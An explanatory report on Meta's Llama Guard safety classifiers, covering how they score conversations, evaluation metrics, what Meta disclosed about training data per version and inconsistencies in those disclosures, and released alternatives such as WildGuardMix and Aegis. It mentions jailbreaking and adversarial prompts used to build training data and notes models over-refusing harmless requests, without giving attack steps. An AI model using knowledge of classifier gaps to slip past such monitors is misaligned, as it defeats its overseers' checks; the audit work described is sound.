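# Llama Guard's undisclosed training data and what independent researchers can check without it

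## How guard classifiers work and what an audit of one needs

Llama Guard is a family of guard classifiers from Meta. A guard classifier is a model that labels a user's message to an AI system, or the system's reply, as safe or unsafe, and often names the kind of harm. Meta published the first Llama Guard in December 2023 and has released several versions since. All of them have open weights, so anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download the trained model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run it.

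Meta has described the models' training examples in a paper and in model cards (the documents a developer publishes with a model, stating its purpose, training and test results), but it has not released the examples themselves. An outsider who wants to know how far to trust Llama Guard therefore has the complete classifier and Meta's account of how it was made, and must work out how much can be established from these.

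### One exchange, from input to verdict

Llama Guard is a language model that Meta has trained to produce a very short text. It generates this text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first version, in which each input has four parts: a list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the AI, the conversation, and the required answer format.

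Llama Guard 3's input includes a taxonomy, which is the published list of harms the classifier is meant to detect, followed by the conversation to classify and an instruction on how to answer. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card lists fourteen harm categories for this version, from S1 (Violent Crimes) to S14 (Code Interpreter Abuse). The instruction tells the model to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories on the second. *Tutorial*, a post by LuisVasquezBSC on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, runs a harmless conversation through the 8-billion-parameter model. A user who has forgotten how to kill a process in Linux, which means stopping a running program, asks for help, and the assistant recommends the kill command followed by the process's ID number. Llama Guard wrote "safe" despite the word "kill".

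At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, so the probability of "unsafe" at the point where the verdict is due can serve as a score between 0 and 1. In the Linux exchange it was about 0.00004. In the thread that ctdfuji started, *How to get the probability score from Llama-Guard*, another user posted an earlier version's output for an exchange in which an assistant tells somebody who feels low to go to a bar and get drunk. The model wrote "unsafe" with probability 0.97 and then the code S2, but the category was less certain than the verdict, since the digit 2 had a probability of only 0.73.

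Whoever runs the classifier then picks a threshold, commonly 0.5, and treats every score above it as unsafe. A homework helper for children might use a lower threshold and a coding assistant a higher one. The score gives more information than the word "safe" or "unsafe" alone. LuisVasquezBSC points out that if "unsafe" has a probability of 0.6 and the software samples its tokens at random, three runs on the same text will give "unsafe" about twice and "safe" about once. Meta instructs users to read the first token, but Llama Guard 3 starts its output with blank lines, so the first token does not contain the verdict. LuisVasquezBSC solved this by adding the blank lines to the input, which forces the next token to be the verdict.

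A labelling guideline tells annotators what counts as safe and unsafe within each category, which a list of category names does not. The input template that Meta published for the first Llama Guard illustrates the difference. Its text for the category Criminal Planning allows an AI to explain how crimes are committed, as long as the answer is not detailed enough to be a roadmap for future ones. Given only the category's name, two careful people could easily disagree about how to label a question on how burglars choose houses.

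Users can change the categories without retraining the model because the categories are part of the input, and Meta explains how in its Llama Guard 4 documentation. To prepare the first version for this, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated category from the input in some training examples and changed the label to "safe", so that the model would learn to judge only by the categories listed in the input.

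Prompt classification, which judges what the user wrote, is a separate task from response classification, which judges what the AI answered. Inan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an AI that answers that the user should steal one from the zoo. The question is fine, but the answer falls under Criminal Planning. The input for prompt classification must leave out the answer, while the input for response classification includes both, since the answer may make little sense without the question.

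### Filters and judges

A company can use a guard classifier to filter the messages users send to its chatbot, the chatbot's replies, or both, blocking any text that scores above the threshold.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Reconstructed* that researchers also use guard classifiers, less visibly, to score attacks on language models and to measure how often models refuse. Someone who tries ten thousand adversarial prompts on a chatbot cannot read every answer, so a guard classifier labels them, and the published success rate is the share it labels "unsafe". Lek and colleagues themselves rely on a guard classifier, Qwen3Guard, when they report that their method turns unsafe prompts into safe ones 60.7% of the time on average. Mistakes by a classifier used for measurement enter the literature as results about other models, whereas a filter's mistakes affect the users of one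 product.

### The measures

To test a guard classifier, researchers run it on examples that people have labelled and count how often its labels match theirs. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3 this way on 665 prompts from Taiwan, a fifth of them unsafe. The model missed 58 unsafe prompts and flagged 14 safe ones, and the rest of the table can be calculated from these figures. The example shows how the arithmetic works, but it isn't a fair measure of the model's ability, because Mandarin is not among the eight languages Meta lists as supported.

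| | Model's verdict: unsafe | Model's verdict: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' label: unsafe | 75 | 58 | 133 |
| Annotators' label: safe | 14 | 518 | 532 |
| Total | 89 | 576 | 665 |

Recall is the share of unsafe items that the model catches: 75 of 133, or 0.564. Precision is the share of its alarms that are right: 75 of 89, or 0.843. The false positive rate is the share of safe items that it wrongly flags: 14 of 532, or 0.026. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

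F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.676

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a model can get a high F1 only if both are high. Accuracy is 89% here, but it is a poor guide because a program that labelled everything "safe" would get 80%.

Precision also depends on the share of unsafe items in the test set. Chu and colleagues drew their 665 prompts from a larger pool in which only 7.18% were unsafe. At that share, precision would drop from 0.84 to about 0.62 even if recall and the false positive rate stayed the same. Precision and F1 are therefore hard to compare across test sets with different shares of unsafe items.

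All these numbers are for a single threshold. If the operator lowers it, the model catches more unsafe items but usually flags more safe ones too. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. To compute it, one plots precision against recall as the threshold moves from 0 to 1, then measures the area under the curve. A model that scores every unsafe item above every safe one gets an AUPRC of 1. Random scores get roughly the share of items that are unsafe, which would be 0.20 on the Taiwanese set, where Llama Guard 3 reached 0.654.

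AUPRC thus measures how well a model ranks items, while F1 measures how well it classifies them at a chosen threshold. The two scores can differ widely. On one set of AI responses, Lek and colleagues measured an AUPRC of 0.91 but an F1 of 0.26 for the smallest version of ShieldGemma, Google's guard classifier, with the threshold at 0.5. The model ranked the responses almost correctly, but the threshold was in the wrong place.

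All of these measures treat the annotators' labels as correct. If the test labels are wrong, or follow a different guideline from the one the model learned, the score is off, and readers can't tell from the score alone by how much.

### Weights, documents and data

How much an auditor can find out depends on the access the developer gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as token probabilities. White-box access gives the auditor the full model, including the ability to train it further. Outside-the-box access covers information about the model and its development, such as methods, source code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

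Casper and colleagues mainly criticized audits of closed commercial systems, where outsiders often get little more than black-box access. With Llama Guard, outside researchers have white-box access but not the training data. Casper and colleagues list data evaluation among the techniques that only outside-the-box access makes possible, so in their scheme access to the weights cannot substitute for it.

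**The weights** let an auditor run the classifier on any text, as often as needed, and read the exact score. The auditor can also run attacks that use the model's gradients to find inputs it gets wrong, study its internal workings, and train it further. Chu and colleagues, for example, retrained Llama Guard 3 on Taiwanese examples with a single graphics processor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. The paper argues that a meaningful audit requires at least some access to the trained model, because only the trained model specifies how the system behaves, but notes that the model alone gives no insight into the developer's process and reasoning. An auditor can establish that Llama Guard flags a certain question without learning whether an annotator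 once labelled a similar question unsafe, or by what rule.

**The documents** state which harms the developer meant the classifier to detect, where the training prompts came from, and who labelled them. An auditor can use them to design sensible tests and to notice where the developer's statements contradict each other or the model's behaviour. Detail matters, and Casper and colleagues remark that a model card is less informative than comprehensive documentation of training and testing. The documents are still the developer's own account, so a claim that annotation was careful is some evidence, but not proof, that it was.

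**The data** let an auditor draw a sample and label it afresh, search for particular items, or count the examples in each category. Casper and colleagues cite dataset audits that found previously unnoticed hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related material in widely used training sets. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* explains that the same training data can yield many different models, depending on the architecture, the settings and the learning algorithm, so reading the data will not show an auditor how the finished model behaves. An auditor needs the weights to examine that behavior.

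Training data for a guard classifier can be described, meaning that a paper or model card characterises them, perhaps with totals and a breakdown by category, or released, meaning that outsiders can obtain them and read them item by item. WildGuardMix and Aegis, two other collections of training examples for guard classifiers, are released, so Lek and colleagues could take 40,000 examples from WildGuardMix and the second version of Aegis to train their own classifier. Nobody outside Meta can do this with Llama Guard's training data, however well they are described, because they have not been released.

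In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) grade how much a company might tell outside evaluators about training data. Their minimal level includes information such as the domains covered in safety training. Their comprehensive level includes the proportions of each category, how the company selected and filtered its data, and the chance to query the datasets under controlled conditions, which goes beyond description but stops short of release. They focus on dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models and discuss guard classifiers only as one safeguard among others. For safeguards, they place classifier weights and safety training datasets together at the highest level of access. Meta has published the weights but not the datasets, so Llama Guard does not fit neatly into any of their levels.

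### What an auditor would want to know about the training data

Label quality is how closely the training labels match what careful annotators would decide under the stated guideline. If enough harmless questions about killing Linux processes were labeled unsafe, the classifier would probably learn to block them. Tests on the weights would reveal the blocking, but researchers would find it harder to tell whether it came from bad labels, too few examples, or behavior inherited from the underlying Llama model.

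An audit also needs to establish whether the training data contain the test questions or close variants of them, a problem called contamination. This can happen without bad faith, since many safety datasets take their prompts from the same few public collections. If a model was trained on the test prompts and their labels, a recall of 0.9 on those prompts is poor evidence of how it will perform on new prompts from real users.

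Policy coverage is how fully the training examples represent the cases that the taxonomy and guideline address. The input can name fourteen categories even if the training data contains few examples of some of them. Outside researchers can easily overlook such a gap, because a harm that is rare in the training data is often rare in the test set too, so errors on it barely change the overall F1.

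## What Meta has said about the training data of each version

Meta keeps Llama Guard's official model cards in its PurpleLlama repository on GitHub, and other accounts have reposted the text on Hugging Face. Later versions reuse data from earlier ones, and Meta mostly describes what it added, so a reader needs all of the cards as well as the research papers.

### Llama Guard 1

Inan and colleagues took their prompts from conversations published by Anthropic, another AI company. In many of these, people try to get something harmful out of an AI assistant. The researchers kept only the first human message of each conversation and had an internal Llama checkpoint (a model state saved during development) write new responses, some complying and some refusing.

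Meta's in-house red team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, labelled the results. For each pair of prompt and response, the annotators recorded whether each part was safe and which category it fell under. Inan and colleagues randomly split the finished set of 13,997 pairs, using three quarters for training and one quarter for testing. They also report how many prompts and how many responses fall into each category. The prompt counts and the response counts each add up to 13,997, so that total refers to pairs rather than to prompts and responses added together.

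In the model card, Meta adds that it obtained the unsafe responses with jailbreaking techniques, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. It also mentions red-teaming examples collected in house as a second source of prompts. Inan and colleagues describe the red team only as annotators. The card is unclear about how the red-team examples were labeled, since Meta mentions annotating only the Anthropic data there.

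This is still the fullest account Meta has given of any version, but it leaves out details an auditor would want. Inan and colleagues do not report how many people did the labelling, whether two people ever judged the same pair, or how often they agreed. They say the red team followed the published taxonomy, which has a few sentences for each category, but not whether the team also had a longer labelling guideline. Anthropic's collections contain many more than 13,997 conversations, and the paper gives no rule for choosing among them. Inan and colleagues express confidence in the labels but do not claim to have covered their policy perfectly.

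### Llama Guard 2

Meta released Llama Guard 2 in April 2024. According to its model card, *Meta Llama Guard 2* (Llama Team, 2024), the company started with Llama Guard 1's training set and obtained labels for a new taxonomy of 11 categories. It took the categories from a list of 13 by MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, and left out Elections and Defamation.

Relabelling thousands of pairs must have been a substantial job, because the six old categories do not correspond one-to-one with the new ones. For example, Criminal Planning used to cover arson, kidnapping and theft, while the new taxonomy puts kidnapping under Violent Crimes and the other two under Non-Violent Crimes. Privacy and Intellectual Property had no counterpart in the old list, so a pair labelled safe in 2023 could be unsafe in 2024. Meta does not say whether the red team, other annotators or a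 language model did the relabelling.

The company also added what it calls hard samples. It took an existing example and prompted Llama 2 70B, one of its own large language models, to write an alternative policy description that would reverse the label. Suppose an assistant tells a user how much of a medicine to take, and the exchange is labeled "unsafe" under Specialized Advice. Llama 2 might rewrite that category to permit dosage information, which would make the same exchange "safe". Deleting categories, as Meta did for Llama Guard 1, could only turn unsafe examples into safe ones, but a rewritten policy can also make a safe example unsafe. Meta does not report how many hard samples it made or whether anybody checked that the new policies reversed the labels.

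A Hugging Face thread started by celmore25, *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, gives some idea of how far these samples helped. A developer had replaced the standard categories with two new ones, politics and competitors of the bank JP Morgan, and the model then labelled a question about Goldman Sachs "safe". A member of Meta's Llama team confirmed that the company had created synthetic training data, meaning data written by a model, to make Llama Guard 2 more adaptable, but warned that it might still fail on categories far from ordinary content moderation. Naming the competitors in the category text raised the "unsafe" score from 0.020 to 0.148, still below a threshold of 0.5. This suggests that the synthetic policies stayed fairly close to the usual harms, though confirming this would require the data.

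Meta does not give the size of the training set, but it says the test set combines the test portion from Llama Guard 1 with held-out samples from "the additional Llama 3 safety data". Developers normally hold samples out of data that they otherwise train on, yet Meta lists no Llama 3 safety data in the training set. The training set may have contained more than Meta lists, or Meta may have held these samples out of the safety training of Llama 3 itself.

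### The Llama Guard 3 models

With Llama Guard 3-8B, released in July 2024, Meta extended the classifier to eight languages and to assistants that search the web or run code. Its model card describes synthetic data in more detail than Meta has for any other version. Meta started with the English data from the earlier models and added human and synthetic examples. To reduce false positives, Meta included some harmless prompts that language models tend to refuse among the multilingual additions.

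For web search, Meta had Llama 3 answer a mixture of collected and synthetic prompts, using results from the Brave search engine. For code, it had one language model write safe and unsafe prompts and another, which had no safety training, write code that complied with them. Meta concentrated the safe examples near the boundary with unsafe ones, where a classifier most easily raises false alarms. Meta does not say in the card whether a person reviewed these examples. If the label only records what Meta asked the first model to write, a prompt that was meant to be unsafe but came out harmless would still be labeled unsafe.

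Meta leaves the labelling out of the card but has disclosed part of it separately. It prompted language models not to refuse adversarial requests, which produced more unsafe responses, and had Llama 3 label those responses. It used both human annotators and Llama 3 to clean the collected samples. Meta found prompts much harder to label than responses, and judged human labels slightly better for prompts, especially in borderline cases. It also reused data it had collected for its chat models' safety training. Meta gives no figures for any of this, so outsiders know that a language model supplied some of the labels but not what share.

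Llama Guard 3-1B is based on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Meta's entry for it in Microsoft's Azure model catalogue, *Llama-Guard-3-1B*, lists 13 categories, one fewer than for the 8-billion-parameter model.

Llama Guard 3 Vision classifies conversations about an image. In *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) report that they collected human-written prompts, each with a matching image, and had in-house Llama models write benign and violating responses. They jailbroke the models to get the violating responses, as Meta had for Llama Guard 1. Either a person or Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest language model, labelled each sample. The researchers also added text-only examples from Llama Guard 3's training set, attaching dummy images to them.

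Chi and colleagues report a final dataset of 22,500 annotated examples for prompt classification and 40,034 for response classification. They give these totals after describing the text-only examples, so the totals probably include them, but they don't say how many were text-only. They also don't report what share of the labels came from the model or where the images came from. Meta's model card for the same classifier, *Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision*, repeats much of the description but leaves out both totals and the text-only examples.

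Chi and colleagues write that if a user uploads a picture of a real person and asks who it is, the labelling guideline counts any response that tries to identify the person as a privacy violation, even if it names the wrong person. An auditor can test a rule this precise directly on the weights, but Meta has published few of them.

### Llama Guard 4 and the Muse models

Meta released Llama Guard 4 in April 2025 as a single classifier for text and images, including several images at once. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 Model Card*, reposted on Hugging Face by the account project-free-llama, describes the training data as a blend of the data from Llama Guard 3-8B and Llama Guard 3 Vision. According to the card, Meta added examples with multiple images, mostly two to five, and multilingual data, some written by expert human annotators and some translated from English.

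Meta gives a ratio of roughly three text-only examples to one with images, but no total. The word "blend" could mean that Meta used all the older data or only a selection. Some of the pairs that the red team labelled in 2023 may therefore still be in Llama Guard 4's training data, but outsiders can't tell how many or what labels they now have. The card does not name the annotators or models that labelled the new examples.

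Llama Guard 4 appears to be Meta's latest public guard classifier. Meta's documentation, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, calls it "our latest safeguard model" and refers readers to the official card on GitHub. Meta has since moved on to a new model family, Muse. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports in *Muse Glimmer* (2026) that Muse Glimmer, released on August 10, 2026, was Meta's first open-weights model since Llama 4. A much larger open-weights model followed in October, announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

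Meta's Hugging Face page for the August release, *muse glimmer*, lists the model's weights, versions for different software and hardware, and a small companion model that speeds up text generation, but no guard classifier. In the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026), Meta strongly recommends adding guardrails and reports that it tested Muse Glimmer with safeguards that filter prompts and responses. Meta does not name the safeguards in that passage. They could be Llama Guard 4, a newer classifier that Meta has not released, or something else.

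### What Meta stopped reporting

The table sets out what Meta has disclosed about each version except the small 3-1B model.

| Version | Source of prompts | Source of responses | Who labelled | Size | Split between training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 (December 2023) | Anthropic conversations; according to the card, also in-house red-teaming | Internal Llama models | In-house red team | 13,997 pairs, including the test portion | 3:1, random |
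| Llama Guard 2 (April 2024) | Training set of Llama Guard 1 | Training set of Llama Guard 1 | Not stated | Not stated | Test portion of Llama Guard 1 plus held-out Llama 3 safety data; ratio not stated |
| Llama Guard 3-8B (July 2024) | Earlier English data; new human and synthetic prompts | Llama 2, Llama 3 and unnamed models | People and Llama 3; shares not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision (2024) | Prompts written by people, with images; text from Llama Guard 3 | In-house Llama models | People or Llama 3.1 405B; shares not stated | 22,500 for prompt classification, 40,034 for response classification | Not stated |
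| Llama Guard 4 (April 2025) | Data of Llama Guard 3-8B and 3 Vision; new multi-image and multilingual data | Not stated for the new data | Not stated | Not stated; about 3:1 text-only to image data | Not stated |

After Llama Guard 1, Meta stopped publishing most of the numbers about its training data. Llama Guard 1 is the only version for which it gave the number of training examples in each category and the ratio of training to test data. It is also the only version for which the documents name a single group of annotators. Meta stopped saying plainly who had done the labelling at a time when language models were taking over part of that work. It still explained the synthetic data for Llama Guard 3-8B in some detail, and Chi and colleagues reported totals for the Vision model a year after the first paper.

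An auditor judging Llama Guard 4 from the documents thus has the best information about its oldest data. That information may be out of date, because the taxonomy has changed since 2023 and Meta must have changed at least some of the labels to match.

### Where the documents disagree

The documents contradict each other on several points, including the size of the first training set. The paper's figures imply about 10,500 training examples, three quarters of 13,997, but Meta puts the number at about 13,000 in the model card. Meta may have included the test portion in the card's figure and rounded 13,997 down to 13,000. Or it may have added about 2,500 in-house red-teaming examples to the 10,500 from the paper. In that case, almost a fifth of the training set would come from a source that Meta mentions in one sentence and never describes.

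The training settings slightly favour 10,500 over 13,000, but they don't settle the matter. Inan and colleagues trained for 500 steps on eight graphics processors with a batch size of 2, and say this was about one pass through the training set. If each processor handled two examples per step, the model saw 500 × 8 × 2 = 8,000 examples, which is closer to the lower number but doesn't fit either well. If the batch size of 2 was for all processors together, the model saw only 1,000 examples, which fits neither. It is also unclear whether a pair counted once or twice, since Meta could use it for both prompt and response classification.

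It is also unclear which Anthropic conversations Meta used. Inan and colleagues describe their source as human preference data about harmlessness but cite a 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues, which is about red-teaming. In the card for Llama Guard 3, Meta instead names hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public collection of human conversations with AI assistants, and cites a different paper, on training a helpful and harmless assistant. The two descriptions may be compatible, because hh-rlhf contains both preference data, in which people compared two responses from an assistant, and transcripts of red-team attempts. An auditor looking for the original prompts would still have to search both parts.

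The documents also differ on how Meta separated training from test data. Inan and colleagues describe a random split. In the card for Llama Guard 2, Meta says that it used Anthropic's own training/test split when it created its internal sets, which it mentions because it had found an overlap with a public benchmark. Both could be true if Meta rebuilt its sets between the two releases, but it does not mention doing so.

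It is unclear which model wrote the responses. In the card for Llama Guard 3, Meta says that the English data used by Llama Guard consist of responses from Llama 2 and Llama 3, and cites the first paper, which appeared in December 2023, four months before Meta released Llama 3. The internal checkpoint that Inan and colleagues used may have been an early Llama 3, or Meta may have added Llama 3 responses later and described the enlarged set under the old name. The second explanation would fit the unexplained "Llama 3 safety data" in the card for Llama Guard 2. It would also explain why Meta implies in the Llama Guard 3 card that the English data include conversations of several turns, although Inan and colleagues had started by cutting every conversation down to its first message. If Meta did add data, the figure of 13,997 pairs covers only the original set.

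Accounts differ on who labelled Llama Guard 4's training data. The chip maker NVIDIA, which offers the model in its catalogue, gives the labelling method as "Human" in *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*. But Meta built the training set partly from the data of Llama Guard 3-8B and Llama Guard 3 Vision, and language models had labelled some of the data for each. "Human" could be right for the whole set only if Meta left out all the machine-labelled examples or had people relabel them, and Meta reports doing neither. NVIDIA may have meant only the new data, or it may have misread Meta's statement that human annotators wrote some of the multilingual examples.

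Meta's own documents deserve more weight than NVIDIA's catalogue entry, since NVIDIA states that it did not develop the model, and the entry lists the details of the test data as "Undisclosed". The entry still matters because a company choosing a guard classifier from the catalogue could easily conclude that people had checked every training label.

Outsiders can't resolve any of these contradictions with the weights and documents alone, but they can investigate another one, about image size. Chi and colleagues write that Llama Guard 3 Vision divides each image into four chunks of 560 by 560 pixels, while Meta writes in the model card that images are rescaled to 224 by 224. Anyone who downloads the model can look up the size in its image-processing settings.

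## What the released datasets show, and where their openness ends

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, released WildGuardMix, and NVIDIA released the Aegis datasets. But both organisations used other companies' models to write or label examples, so parts of the datasets' history remain hidden.

### WildGuardMix

In *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit*, Dziri (2024) announced the release of WildGuardMix on June 28, 2024, together with WildGuard, the classifier Ai2 trained on it. WildGuard judges whether a prompt is harmful, whether a response is harmful, and whether the response refuses the request. The dataset has a label for each judgment, but prompts without a response have only the first. Refusal needs its own label because a response can be harmless but unhelpful, as when an assistant refuses to explain how to kill a Python process.

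*WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes four sources for the training portion of its dataset, WildGuardTrain: ordinary synthetic prompts, adversarial synthetic prompts, real users' messages, and prompts that people wrote for earlier safety datasets. For the ordinary harmful prompts, the researchers listed narrow topics within 13 kinds of harm and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write requests about them. GPT-4 also wrote harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about striking a match safely. To make the adversarial versions, the researchers collected jailbreaking tactics from real chats and worked two to seven of them into each prompt. They then had a group of language models respond to the prompts, with an added instruction to either comply or refuse.

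The real messages come from two public chat collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The prompts from earlier datasets all originally come from Anthropic's public collections, including hh-rlhf. A smaller batch of synthetic items targets responses that an early version of the classifier had mislabelled, most of them helpful answers with warnings attached.

| Part of WildGuardTrain | Calculation | Items |
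|---|---|---|
| Synthetic prompts with responses | 17,821 prompts × 2 responses | 35,642 |
| Synthetic prompts alone | 10,451 + 3,086 + 11,289 + 11,411 | 36,237 |
| Items for difficult responses | 1,167 × 3 | 3,501 |
| Real users' messages | 944 harmful + 944 benign | 1,888 |
| Prompts from earlier datasets | 7,361 benign + 2,130 harmful | 9,491 |
| Total | | 86,759 |

The parts add up exactly to the published total and match the other breakdown that Rao and colleagues give, of 48,783 standalone prompts and 37,976 prompt-response pairs. This only shows that the researchers counted consistently, but anyone with the files can also count the rows. Nobody outside Meta can count the first Llama Guard's training examples to find out whether there were 10,500 or 13,000.

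The breakdown by harm category adds up to 75,360 synthetic items, 20 fewer than the table above implies. Ai2's headline figure of 92,000 examples adds test labels to training items. Its 5,299 test items are the sum of 1,756 labels for prompt harm, 1,766 for response harm and 1,777 for refusal, so it counts most test pairs three times. Rao and colleagues also write that they started with 1,725 test pairs, which is fewer than any of the three label counts. On Hugging Face, Ai2 listed the whole dataset at 88,500 rows in late 2024. That is about right for 86,759 training items plus some 1,700 test pairs, but the listing is too rounded to settle the discrepancy, which someone with the files could do in minutes.

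Researchers can also use released data to run experiments that a description of the data wouldn't allow. Rao and colleagues removed the 1,888 real messages, about 2% of the training set, and retrained the classifier. Its F1 on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real users' prompts, fell from 0.708 to 0.605. Anyone with the data can repeat this experiment or remove a different set of examples, but only Meta can measure how much worse Llama Guard would perform without its in-house red-teaming examples.

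In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B, the model underlying the first Llama Guard, on WildGuardTrain. The resulting classifier averaged an F1 of 0.860 for prompt classification on five public benchmarks, against 0.744 for Llama Guard. Both classifiers start from the same model, so most of the gap probably comes from the training examples and how the researchers used them. The comparison somewhat favours WildGuardTrain, because one of the benchmarks is the Aegis test set and WildGuardTrain includes prompts from the Aegis training set.

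### Aegis and Aegis 2.0

NVIDIA's first dataset is closer in design to Llama Guard's original data. In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) took prompts from hh-rlhf and had a Mistral AI model write the responses. They collected 26,541 examples and used 11,000 in the paper's experiments, which they ran while annotation was still under way. Twelve annotators labelled the data, with at least three judging each example. They could choose several harm categories, "Safe", or "Needs Caution" for ambiguous cases, which a developer can later treat as safe or unsafe depending on the product.

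The annotators judged each conversation as a whole, so their label may not apply to the response alone. If a user asks how to mail a bomb and the assistant refuses, the conversation contains an unsafe request but the answer is fine. The version of Aegis that NVIDIA had released also did not separate conversations into turns. When Rao and colleagues used it as a benchmark, they therefore used only the 359 standalone prompts in the test portion and left out response classification.

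In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) enlarged the dataset to 34,248 items (16,880 standalone prompts and 17,368 prompt-response pairs) and labelled prompts and responses separately. The prompts come from hh-rlhf and three other public collections, one of them a set of jailbreaks that people had shared online. Mistral 7B again wrote most of the responses, but it complied with so many harmful requests that the dataset had too few refusals. The researchers therefore had Google's Gemma 2 27B write 5,200 refusals and labelled all of them safe.

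The taxonomy has 12 core categories and nine finer ones, such as malware and fraud. The finer categories came from the annotators, who could describe a harm in their own words when none of the core categories applied. All 12 annotators lived in the United States. Eight had a background in creative writing and four in engineering.

Language models labelled most of the harmful responses in Aegis 2.0, although Ghosh and colleagues list its training set as human-labelled. The annotators' majority vote on a conversation became the label for its prompt. If the vote was "safe", the response was labelled safe too. If it was "unsafe", three language models voted on whether the response was harmful. A response's label may therefore not show what people thought of it.

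The two Aegis papers also give the same number of annotations, 86,736, for different numbers of examples. Without the synthetic refusals, Aegis 2.0 has 29,048 human-annotated items, and three annotations for each would make 87,144. Some items may have had fewer than three annotations, but it seems more likely that the researchers carried over the old figure. Files that include every annotator's vote, rather than only the final labels, would settle the question.

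### Access and licences

Rao and colleagues planned to require users of WildGuardMix to agree to terms of use, since the data could help someone produce harmful content. Ai2 requires such an agreement for the classifier. According to its *Model Card for WildGuard*, Ai2 automatically grants access to anyone who accepts its guidelines and fills in a form with their name, organisation, location and intended use. The model's Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use, but the form also asks people to agree to use the model for research purposes. These terms cover only the model, so a company that wants to train on the dataset would need to check the dataset's own terms.

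The restrictions matter most to companies that want to build products from the data, and less to auditors who only want to read the examples. Ghosh and colleagues point out that GPT-4 generated 85% of WildGuardTrain, which they think limits its commercial use, and they cite licensing restrictions as their reason for not labeling Aegis 2.0 with WildGuard.

Ghosh and colleagues promised to release Aegis 2.0 under a licence that permits commercial use, with monitored access. The dataset is now also called Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2. The AI security company Mindgard uses it in its product, and Mindgard's *AI safety datasets* lists the licence as CC-BY-4.0, which allows anyone to reuse the data with attribution.

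Mindgard counts 33,416 items, 832 fewer than in the Aegis 2.0 paper, and its test set has 1,964 items, compared with 1,984 in the paper. NVIDIA may have removed duplicates, withheld some texts or revised the dataset after publication. An auditor should record which version they checked, because the downloadable files may not exactly match the data described in the paper.

### How far "fully open" goes

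WildGuard, which Rao and colleagues call "fully open", is far more open than Llama Guard because people can obtain both its weights and its training examples. But the labels came largely from closed models. GPT-4 labelled the prompts from earlier datasets and checked the synthetic items, and OpenAI's Moderation API, an online service for detecting harmful text, labelled the real users' messages.

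An auditor can see every label but not how the labelling model reached it. The instructions don't help much. Rao and colleagues ask GPT-4 in their published classification prompt whether an assistant should answer the request under "reasonable AI assistant policies", and leave GPT-4 to decide what is reasonable. An auditor could give even a vague guideline for human labellers to new annotators and see how they apply it. But nobody can rerun this labelling if OpenAI changes or withdraws GPT-4 or the Moderation API. The Moderation API was also a surprising choice, since it reached an F1 of only 0.121 on prompts in the researchers' own test set.

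Rao and colleagues filtered the main synthetic part of the data and had people check a sample of 500 items. They considered this unnecessary for the 11,379 prompts from public chats and earlier datasets and the 3,501 items for difficult responses, which together make up 17% of the training set. Outsiders can fill this gap by checking their own sample. They can start without hiring annotators, because 3,099 of the prompts also appear in the Aegis training set, where people labelled them. Comparing the two sets of labels would show where GPT-4 and NVIDIA's annotators disagree.

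The first Aegis classifiers have a more serious gap, because two of the three are further-trained versions of Llama Guard. Ghosh and colleagues started with Meta's model, which they describe as trained "on proprietary data", and trained it on their 11,000 examples. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Both classifiers therefore still contain the weights Meta trained on its own examples, and someone who reads all of the Aegis data will learn only about the second stage of training.

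In their comparison of moderation tools, Rao and colleagues mark the Aegis classifiers as having available training data. This is correct for the data NVIDIA added, but the yes-or-no column leaves out that two of the classifiers are built on Llama Guard, whose training data is undisclosed. The third is based on NVIDIA's own 43-billion-parameter model, so it does not have this problem.

For Aegis 2.0, Ghosh and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's general-purpose chat model, instead of Llama Guard. This avoids Llama Guard's data, but Meta had already given the chat model its own safety training, also on unreleased examples. Training on Aegis 2.0 raised the chat model's F1 on WildGuardMix's test prompts from 0.806 to 0.821. Response classification improved more, from 0.647 to 0.757. At least for prompts, the classifier had most of its ability on this test before it saw the released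 data, so the data can explain only part of its behaviour.

GPT-4 also indirectly influenced Aegis 2.0, although the NVIDIA researchers wanted to avoid this. They chose the three models that vote on responses by testing which combination agreed best with WildGuard on 2,000 examples. WildGuard had learned from GPT-4's labels, so this favored models that judge somewhat as GPT-4 does. Readers couldn't discover this from the released labels and know it only because Ghosh and colleagues described the selection in their appendix.

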